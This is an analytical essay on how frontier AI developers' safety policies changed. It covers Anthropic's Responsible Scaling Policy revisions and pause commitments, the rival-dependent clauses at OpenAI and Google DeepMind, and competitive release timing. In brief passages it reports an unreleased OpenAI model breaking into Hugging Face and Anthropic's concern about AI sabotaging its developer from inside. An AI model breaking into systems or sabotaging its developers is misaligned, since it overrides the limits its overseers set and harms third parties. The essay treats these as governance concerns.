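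In the log, Anthropic explains this by how each kind of harm would come about. Chemical and biological weapons become a much greater danger when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that only a few employees could steal the model, so they didn't affect the risk much. With AI that automates research, it was mainly worried that the AI itself would sabotage the company from inside.

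This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because an insider who stole the weights could publish them and give everyone a model without safeguards. Karnofsky has also said that some people took the ASL-3 standard to cover skilled employees with authorised access, and that protecting against them would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. His explanation differs from the one in the log and suggests that the release date was relevant. Neither explanation mentions a rival, though a company without rivals could have taken longer.

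### What version 3.0 moved, kept and added

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. For each dangerous capability, Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Provision | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping when safeguards are inadequate | Promised, with an exception for careless rivals | Promised only in certain competitive situations |
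| ASL-3 protections | Required above certain thresholds | Kept whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required for the most capable models | Recommended to the industry |
| Safety case for AI that can replace a junior researcher | Required | Threshold removed |
| Risk Reports | None | Every three to six months |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | None | Public goals that don't bind the company |
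| Outside review | Input from experts | Required for some reports on the most capable models |

Security is the clearest case of a requirement that became a recommendation. Under version 2.2 of the policy, a model that could dramatically speed up AI development needed at least enough protection to prevent theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic now recommends a roughly equivalent standard, Security Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, to every frontier developer. Its own plan for such a model includes experimental security projects and close monitoring of its internal development, but doesn't commit the company to any particular security level.

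Anthropic weakened its promise to build stronger safeguards later, but Williams and Freund stress that it lowered none of the safeguards it already had. It kept its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against misuse, access controls and rewards for people who find jailbreaks.

Anthropic's plan and its recommendations differ most for the most dangerous models. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for models that could help beginners make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and for models with an opportunity to commit serious sabotage. It states no such expectation for models that could help experts create new weapons or that could automate research. For models that could automate research, it recommends that developers prevent misuse even by their own chief executives, which is much broader than the insider rule of the previous May.

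The main addition is the Risk Report, which covers all public models and any internal ones that could be significantly more dangerous. Anthropic has to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the comparison with other companies plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

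The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable", and the company grades its own progress on them. By April 2026 it had met two, by launching its experimental security projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These are real steps, though launching the security projects is much easier than making them work.

Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusion. When it announced the rewrite, the company said that its current models didn't yet require outside review but that it was running trials (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund object that Anthropic will be evaluating itself in the meantime. They suggest that it could commit to working with outside reviewers, which would encourage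 suitable organisations to form.

Version 3.0 also dropped the reference to cyber operations, which the earlier policy had only ever listed as a capability to watch. Yet Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models from February to June 2026 because their cyber safeguards weren't ready. So one of its most expensive acts of restraint concerned a danger for which its scaling policy had no threshold. This gives some support to the view that the company's judgement matters more than the text of its policy.

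### What remains of the pause commitment

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
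| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These situations leave out what may be the most likely case, in which Anthropic has several close competitors and at least one of them is careless or can't show that it isn't. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, however dangerous its own model is.

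The effect of uncertainty has also changed. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic couldn't tell whether its model was dangerous, it had to assume it was. Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay only if it has "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" about its competitors, so it may continue if it can't tell what they are doing. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of the situations applies.

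Suppose OpenAI adopted the same appendix, and the two companies were evenly matched with no other close competitors. Each company's promise would take effect only once the other could make a strong safety case, so if neither could, neither would have to delay. If both could, both would have to keep up the standard. The appendix might therefore help preserve good practice, but it gives neither company a reason to be the first to make a strong safety case. Karnofsky thinks its benefits and costs are both fairly small, and regards it mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions.

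In version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. The company described this as a clarification, since nothing in version 3.0 had prevented it from pausing. The addition makes clear that Anthropic had not ruled out pausing alone, but a company can do that whether or not its policy says so.

Appendix A applies only to highly capable models, so its scope depends on how Anthropic defines them. Version 3.0 defined them as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, models qualify if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because AI is automating research, and looks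 likely to accelerate further. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if normal progress makes AI development nine times more effective in a year, progress at twice that pace would make it about 81 times more effective.

Anthropic also specified that the second test isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it is dramatically faster than it would be without AI. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, which steady progress doesn't show. But this means AI could do much of the research, and make up for a slowdown from other causes, without triggering Appendix A or mandatory outside review.

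The other revisions since February have both tightened and loosened the policy. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose each redaction but lets it limit access to the full reports to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them.

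### The reasons for the rewrite

In the policy itself, Anthropic attributes the change mainly to a "collective action problem" among rival developers. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Kaplan made much the same argument to TIME.

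Anthropic then concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", though it considers it likely enough to prepare for. July's version 3.4 kept that sentence. By the company's own account, no competitor had yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, so the competitive-necessity defence of version 3.0 rests on a forecast. A forecast can be a good reason to act, and a company will look better if it changes its rules early than if it waits until the last moment. But Anthropic already had a clause for careless rivals, so the forecast alone doesn't explain why it needed a new policy.

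Unclear thresholds put Anthropic in what Karnofsky calls the grey zone, where it cannot show whether the risk is low or high. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and longer laboratory studies take so much time that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Anthropic still knew what to do under the old policy, because it had promised to assume the worst, and it says it did apply the stricter safeguards in such cases. Its difficulty was persuading anyone else to act on evidence like this.

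Chris Painter of METR told TIME that giving up sharp thresholds might have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm, according to thezvi. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that the old thresholds might not have set off much of an alarm either. Still, they required the company to decide at a particular point whether it could go on, which a series of gradually more worrying Risk Reports does not. Painter did like the emphasis on open reporting, and readers who compare the reports over time may notice the trend.

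Weak regulation is closely tied to the problem of rivals, since a law could bind them all. When Anthropic wrote the first policy, it hoped that governments would see the danger and help to meet the hardest requirements by the time they applied, but that hadn't happened by 2026. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it, and that its efforts seem to fall short of what its own argument implies. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, adds that developers help to create political will by what they tell the public, so it isn't simply something Anthropic has to adapt to. The old exception would have required Anthropic to invest significantly in the case for regulation. The new policy requires it only to describe its advocacy, and only when it judges the risk from the industry to be high and relies on its rivals' conduct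 to justify going ahead.

Anthropic's evidence that the required security was infeasible is weaker than it looks. In its announcement, the company quotes a RAND report as saying that Security Level 5, meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". But the standard Anthropic moved to the industry column is roughly Level 4, although the old policy allowed that the most capable models might need more. Anthropic had also written in May 2025 that it believed the required safeguards "are achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it said that the strongest safeguards might be "outright impossible" without collective action.

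Karnofsky claims that Anthropic couldn't have been ready in time without something like a pause. This is weaker than saying that it was impossible to be ready, and it rests on the assumption that the company shouldn't pause. The argument from security therefore depends on the argument about rivals. If falling behind were acceptable, slow progress on security would only have been a reason to develop models more slowly.

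The remaining reason is the pressure to declare models safe. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure, and Williams and Freund also list it among the justifications for the change. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

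Anthropic wasn't escaping a pause, though the timing looks bad. If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to keep ASL-3 security and publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. It was already publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and version 3.0 added sabotage as a category of risk. The episode mainly suggests that Karnofsky was right about how uncertain these judgements had become. The rewritten policy doesn't remove the pressure, because declaring a model highly capable can still lead to outside review or a delay.

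### What people thought Anthropic had promised

In 2023 a critic on LessWrong complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing" were "very clear", and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

Habryka doubted that the commitment would ever stop the company. He argued that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it liked. Hubinger answered that Anthropic had to complete the list before it had an ASL-3 model, which could mean waiting, but he agreed that this was a relatively weak commitment to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether the policy would force a pause, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%, according to thezvi.

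After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy clearly stated where its lines were, and hadn't claimed that they would never move. His earlier comments fit that reading, since he was answering a complaint about clarity. But most people who hear that a company "commits to pausing" at a line won't expect it to move the line before getting there.

Habryka also says that on more than a dozen occasions Anthropic employees told him the policy bound the company, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Some told him they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. He adds that Karnofsky had always described a weaker commitment.

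These recollections of private conversations come from a single critic of Anthropic, but people at the company have confirmed much of his account. Karnofsky acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that the company is responsible for that impression. Drake Thomas, another employee, says that much of the original text and many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He thinks this showed "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself among those who acted poorly.

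Thomas disputes part of the charge. He thinks Hubinger's comment is a bad example of the problem, that early versions were hugely ambiguous, and that Anthropic follows its published policies while they are in force. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance, asked him whether staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Thomas expected that staff had dismissed some critics this way and agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he said voluntary commitments were meant to make regulation more likely by showing that they worked.

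He also said that by January 2025 staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0. Anthropic published version 2.2 four months later, and it still opened with the public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Mowshowitz says he has confirmed that the board approved the change only shortly before Anthropic announced it. Still, someone who joined in 2025 because of that commitment would have wanted to know that colleagues were already discussing its removal.

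### The right change and a broken promise

Supporters of version 3.0 mostly argue that it will have better consequences, while critics mostly argue that people should keep their promises. Habryka thinks both are right. He calls the old policy obviously unworkable and says that Anthropic, given its aims, should never have published it. He thinks the company was right to abandon the policy and that others should hold it accountable for breaking its word. He wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but thinks it would be odd to stop because of the policy, since the company would look as if it had accidentally knocked itself out of the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

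Mowshowitz agrees that a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't remove the consequences of breaking it. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise its policy, and that does make a difference. But an employer might likewise offer a generous pension and reserve the right to change the terms. If the company can't afford the pension, it may be right to cut it, and it is much better to announce this early. The people who took the job because of the pension still have a reasonable complaint, and they would be foolish to take the next offer at face value.

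Mowshowitz similarly thinks Anthropic should stop calling its new promises commitments and say that it is "intending" to keep them. Sam Bowman of Anthropic argues that the company is trying to work out which firm commitments have the most effect in a political environment it misjudged. Habryka answers that nobody can work this out by making firm commitments, because a commitment made as an experiment isn't firm. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The company's November 2026 training delay could test this if it lasts.

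Williams and Freund judge the rewrite by comparing it with what else Anthropic could have done. They describe three options:

- Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind and, in its view, losing its ability to do safety research.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the exception when the time came, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
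- It could drop the commitment, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They disliked the rewrite at first and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they never thought a pause was very likely, so they give its loss less weight than others do.

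Their objection to using the exception also applies, to some extent, to the policy they prefer. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The company now has to publish the argument and get the board's approval, which should help, but it still has a reason to make the added risk look small.

The comparison also leaves out a narrower change that Anthropic could have made. It could have moved the exception for careless rivals to the front of the policy, stated it plainly, and kept the promise to stop in every other case. The old exception applied only if a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to pass the thresholds first, even when the added risk isn't small. Fear of careless competitors doesn't fully explain that, because a company that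 passes them first may be setting the pace for its rivals.

Karnofsky considered having Anthropic draft the new policy but keep it until it had to use the exception. He doesn't think that would have been obviously wrong. He rejected it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because using the exception under pressure would have taught other companies that they could scrap such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. The second reason is a fair argument for acting early, but Anthropic could also have made the narrower change early, relaxing its most demanding security targets while keeping the promise to stop when no rival was about to pass it.

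## Rules at OpenAI and Google that depend on rivals

In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to its safety requirements that applies when rivals are careless. Within six months, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks whose requirements can also vary with what other developers do.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, covers AI that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt development until it has worked out what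 those safeguards should be.

The framework then makes an exception. If another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
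- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this claim.

The reasoning is that a careless rival raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause covers Critical models, but a rival's release alone wouldn't be enough, since all four conditions would still apply. It isn't clear whether the clause could also lift the halt on development.

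*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the new version, mentions only rivals that release a risky system, while the framework itself also covers rivals that merely develop one. The difference matters because anyone can test a released model, whereas OpenAI would have great trouble confirming how a competitor protects a model it has not released.

OpenAI can also take account of careless rivals without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews safeguards and advises the company's leaders, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. If similar models with weak safeguards are already on the market, the group may accept weaker safeguards on OpenAI's own model. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but the four conditions don't apply to this judgement.

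The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, OpenAI has less need for an exception, because it can decide how strict the normal rule is.

### The framework in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it had decided that the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a site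 that hosts AI models, and because OpenAI's new model Astra seemed to be reaching the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

The rewrite has taken a while. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. No replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes stricter reviews at each stage of a model's development. So the clause still seems to be in force, probably because OpenAI hasn't finished the new version rather than because it decided to keep the clause.

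### Google DeepMind's comparisons with other models

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, came out on 17 April. Comparisons with other developers appear in several of its ordinary rules rather than in a single clause like OpenAI's.

One rule covers the release of models that people could misuse for serious harm. Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable partly by looking at what is already available. It reasons in its framework that releasing its own model is less likely to add much risk if another company's public model is equally capable and has less effective safeguards.

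Google DeepMind's framework recommends a level of security against theft for each dangerous capability, but a model can also pass if the company judges its security adequate for another reason, such as matching or exceeding the security of similar models. The company may also lower the recommended level if other public models are just as capable and less secure. It says its recommendations are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. For AI that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities, it recommends roughly the security level that Anthropic now recommends to the industry, and likewise says that the whole field must adopt it.

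Under the framework, Google doesn't make the same comparison when deciding whether to deploy a model that might act against its developers' wishes. This is sensible, because one company's badly behaved model doesn't make another's any safer. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the damage would have been the same however careless other laboratories were. Misuse is different, since blocking help to a terrorist on Google's model may achieve little if a rival's model already offers the same help. OpenAI's adjustment clause covers both self-improving AI and weapons without making this distinction.

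| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about rivals | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it | Part of the company's own assessment |
| Standard compared with rivals | More protective | Matching can be enough for security |
| Limit on risk | No meaningful increase overall | Remaining risk must be acceptable |
| Public acknowledgement | Required | No equivalent rule |

Google DeepMind aims to tell governments if one of its models reaches a critical threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". But if it has judged a release acceptable because similar models are already public, it may conclude that it has nothing to report. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. It also notes that v3.1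 was the first version Google DeepMind published without a press release.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google DeepMind released the second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, according to the list in *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The same day, Google removed from its AI Principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage.

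Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the new principles in a blog post, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer list applications that Google won't pursue.

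Google's justification is a weaker form of the competitive-necessity defence than OpenAI's clause. Hassabis and Manyika described competition between countries and didn't say that a particular rival had left Google without a choice. Google also removed the whole list, although a narrow exception for defensive work for democratic governments would have addressed much of their concern. And it set no condition for restoring the pledge, whereas OpenAI ties any adjustment to something a rival has done.

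### How standards can fall while everyone keeps their promise

Suppose that laboratories A, B and C each score 80 out of 100 for the strictness of their safeguards. Each promises that whenever it lowers its standard, it will stay at least one point stricter than its laxest rival. (They couldn't all promise to be stricter than their laxest rival all the time, because the laxest of the three would always be breaking its word.)

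If every laboratory can measure the others accurately, the damage is limited. Suppose C breaks its promise and drops to 60. A and B may then drop to 61 without breaking theirs. But C now has no laxer rival, so its rule doesn't allow it to go any lower, and the decline stops. C's broken promise has still lowered A and B by 19 points each, although both kept theirs.

Errors in measurement make things much worse. A laboratory knows about all of its own safeguards but only some of its rivals', so suppose that each underrates the others by five points. A looks at two rivals with a true score of 80, believes they are at 75, and lowers its own standard to 76. It thinks it is still a point stricter than they are. Then B looks at A:

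| Step | Laboratory | True score of its laxest rival | What it believes that score is | Its new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80 | 75 | 76 |
| 2 | B | 76 | 71 | 72 |
| 3 | C | 72 | 67 | 68 |
| 4 | A | 68 | 63 | 64 |
| 5 | B | 64 | 59 | 60 |
| 6 | C | 60 | 55 | 56 |

The slide can continue for as long as the errors do, even though nobody has lied or knowingly broken a promise. Standards fall because the five-point error is larger than the promised one-point margin. If the laboratories had promised to stay six points stricter, A would have needed a score of 81 at the first step and couldn't have lowered its standard at all. OpenAI promises to be "more protective" than a careless rival but doesn't say by how much. Google DeepMind's "match or exceed" allows a margin of zero.

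### What would stop the slide

A fixed minimum limits how far standards can fall. If no laboratory could go below 70, C would stop there at the third step and A and B would eventually join it, leaving all three ten points below where they began. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy sets such a minimum by keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do. The rival-dependent provisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't contain one.

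Whether OpenAI's condition about overall risk works as a minimum standard depends on what OpenAI compares the new risk with. Each step in the table lowers one laboratory's standard by 12 points at most, and a company could argue that such a step doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk in a world that already contains lax rivals. The condition would be much stronger if OpenAI had to count the whole fall in standards since the first adjustment, including its rivals' share.

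An independent assessor could correct the error by telling A that its rivals really were at 80, and the slide would never begin. OpenAI's clause requires confirmation but lets OpenAI do the confirming. This may be hard, because InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, say the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Under its clause, OpenAI should keep its safeguards in place as long as it doesn't know. Under Anthropic's Appendix A, a lack of knowledge has the opposite effect, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors.

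OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine its safeguards. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements could help OpenAI prove that it is stricter than a rival, but it would also need similar findings about the rival.

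A duty to announce also helps to correct errors. If B had to say publicly that it was lowering its standard because A had dropped to 71, A could reply that its real score was 76. But C would also learn from the announcement that it may go lower, so without a fixed minimum, the duty could speed up the decline in standards as well as expose it. Of the two companies, only OpenAI has such a duty.

### Whether anyone has used these clauses

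No laboratory is publicly known to have invoked such a clause. For OpenAI, that is fairly good evidence that it hasn't happened, because the company would have had to acknowledge it. OpenAI's announcements in the second half of 2026 were mostly about stricter rules. One of these rules requires monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing required, according to Constantin. A rival that did without such monitoring would save a lot of money, so OpenAI may first be tempted to use its clause for a safeguard of this kind.

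Anthropic replaced its own exception in February 2026, and in July it still said that the situation it feared had not arisen. The lack of a known case at Google DeepMind means very little, because its staff can take other companies' models into account in any ordinary review and outsiders might not hear about it.

### The case for such clauses

A company under enough pressure will probably loosen its rules whether or not they contain an exception. If so, a public exception with conditions is better than staff reinterpreting the rule when they need to, because employees and governments can object to the exception before anyone uses it. This argument supports OpenAI's clause more than Google DeepMind's framework, which openly states that rivals matter but doesn't commit the company to disclosing when they have affected its decisions.

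Such clauses can also be right on their merits. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses also blocks some honest biologists. If everyone can use an equally capable model without a filter, the filter still blocks those biologists, while terrorists use the other model. A rule that ignored this would sometimes do more harm than good.

Rules that depend on rivals might even discourage carelessness. When a shop promises to match its competitors' prices, a competitor has less reason to cut them, because it won't keep the extra customers for long. A laboratory that expects its rivals to loosen their safeguards in response may likewise see less to gain from loosening its own. But this works only if rivals can see the change and respond quickly. It also assumes that the laboratory would lose something if everyone became less careful, and one that thinks the danger is small might welcome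 lower costs for everyone.

The claim that companies would loosen their rules anyway is also easy to overstate. Without an exception, a company has to break its word in public to loosen its safeguards, and it can lose staff and credibility, as Anthropic found when it dropped its pause commitment. An exception lets the company truthfully say that it followed its policy, which makes the compromise more honest but also less damaging to the company.

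Altman and Brockman have since proposed common standards, under which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before its models pass a given level of capability. The proposal aims to keep companies that put safety first from suffering for it, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. A common standard would serve as a fixed minimum, and OpenAI would need its clause much less. But the proposal does not say who would enforce the limits. It would also measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI has published its own scores, but InfoCom notes that they come from internal code and that nobody outside the company can check them.

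## Faster releases and shorter testing

A laboratory can respond to its rivals by releasing a model sooner or testing it for less time, without changing any written policy. How far competition excuses this depends partly on whether the laboratory was keeping up with its rivals or setting the pace for them.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had roughly 50 employees and a new chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's profile for TIME, Amodei knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he worried about starting a race and chose more internal safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

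Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected he had been right to wait, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In early 2026, Amodei told a podcast that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, NDTV reports. He thought it had probably gained the world a few months in return.

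The figure of billions is a guess, since nobody knows whether Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT. Still, this is good evidence that Anthropic once gave up a large commercial opportunity to avoid speeding up its rivals. The competitive-necessity defence is at its most convincing for Anthropic's later decision to release Claude, because OpenAI had already done what Anthropic was worried about, and a second chatbot of the same kind added much less to the race than the first.

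In the TIME profile, Amodei compared his decision to a prisoner's dilemma, because the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. Karnofsky has since denied that the laboratories are in one. Jack Clark was more cheerful about competition, saying "Bring it on" because Anthropic's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". What happened in 2022 doesn't fit that bet very well, though Anthropic's later growth shows that a company can survive a costly delay.

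### The understanding that it wouldn't push the frontier

In Anthropic's early years, several people came to believe that the company had a general policy of this kind. The writer Gwern Branwen recalls understanding from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its research, but would release only second-best ones and let someone else raise the public standard first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression that it had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. According to thezvi, Ruben Bloom says that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic "commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less. Mowshowitz had the same impression and says that people made major life decisions because of it.

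Anthropic's written statements were weaker. In its 2023 core views, the company said it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, but it did not promise to stay behind the frontier. One of its researchers later recalled that the early strategy was a fairly amorphous one of thinking carefully about when to release, and that it had since become a plan to scale within the limits of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Oliver Habryka believes that Anthropic broke a promise on this, but he concedes that most of the evidence is private and looks ambiguous from outside.

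At first Anthropic behaved as Branwen expected. Claude 2, released in July 2023, was clearly weaker than GPT-4, which was four months old. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which Perrigo notes was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. TIME's *The Leadership Brief* called its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's "latest broadside" in the race with OpenAI.

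Anthropic didn't announce a change of policy, so it gave no reason for one, competitive or otherwise. If investors and recruits had simply misunderstood, the company could have corrected them, but Mowshowitz sees no sign that it did. The misunderstanding helped Anthropic raise money and hire people who worried about AI, so his complaint is fair even if nobody lied.

The supposed policy of releasing only what rivals had already matched would also have made it much easier for Anthropic to defend its releases as competitively necessary, because it could always have said truthfully that another company did it first. Anthropic could no longer say this once it began to release the best models available.

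### Which company set the pace

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one capabilities index. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in early 2024. By Epoch's count, 17 models led between then and the end of June 2026, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but OpenAI was often only overtaking itself. A later edition of Epoch AI's scores also has 17 leaders over the same period, and the lead passes from one company to another just nine times. The index rises by 36.3 points in all, divided like this:

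| Company | Models that took the lead | Points they added to the record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 29.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.3 |

Anthropic's models account for about 6% of the rise. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher than GPT-4, far less than the uncertainty in either score. By this measure, Anthropic mostly followed OpenAI's lead.

Anthropic's other two leaders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The news site ProPakistani reported at the time that Fable 5 was the first Anthropic model to lead since 3.5 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.6 came very close in February 2026, but OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored slightly higher, on the same day. Epoch sometimes revises its scores, which can reverse gaps this small. Its July article had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead of Fable 5, but the later edition puts Fable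 5 ahead.

The index understates Anthropic's position in the first half of 2026 because it ranks only released models, and Anthropic was still holding back its Mythos-class models, which Amodei thought were months ahead. An average of 50 benchmarks can also hide a lead in one profitable use, which can put rivals under great pressure. In April, Mowshowitz described Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as "very clearly the frontier".

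Anthropic has also been releasing models faster. Epoch's later list includes seven Anthropic models from all of 2025 and seven from 2026 up to 24 July.

### Why a leader needs a different defence

A laboratory that trails a rival can justify a release by pointing to the rival's existing product. If its new model is about as capable as one that anyone can buy, releasing it adds little danger, and keeping it back mostly sends customers to the rival. To make this argument, the laboratory only needs to show what its rival has already released.

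A leader is the first to make a capability public, so it can't say that rivals already offer the same thing and can only predict that they soon will. How soon determines whether it can do more testing and still release first. A leader that wants eight more weeks of testing can do so if its nearest rival is twelve weeks behind, but if the rival is five weeks behind, the leader will release three weeks after it.

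A leading laboratory that cites competition to justify shorter testing should say how far ahead it thinks it is, and why coming second for a few weeks would be worse for safety than skipping the tests. Anthropic partly accepts this in its scaling policy, where it promises to delay in some circumstances while it has a significant lead.

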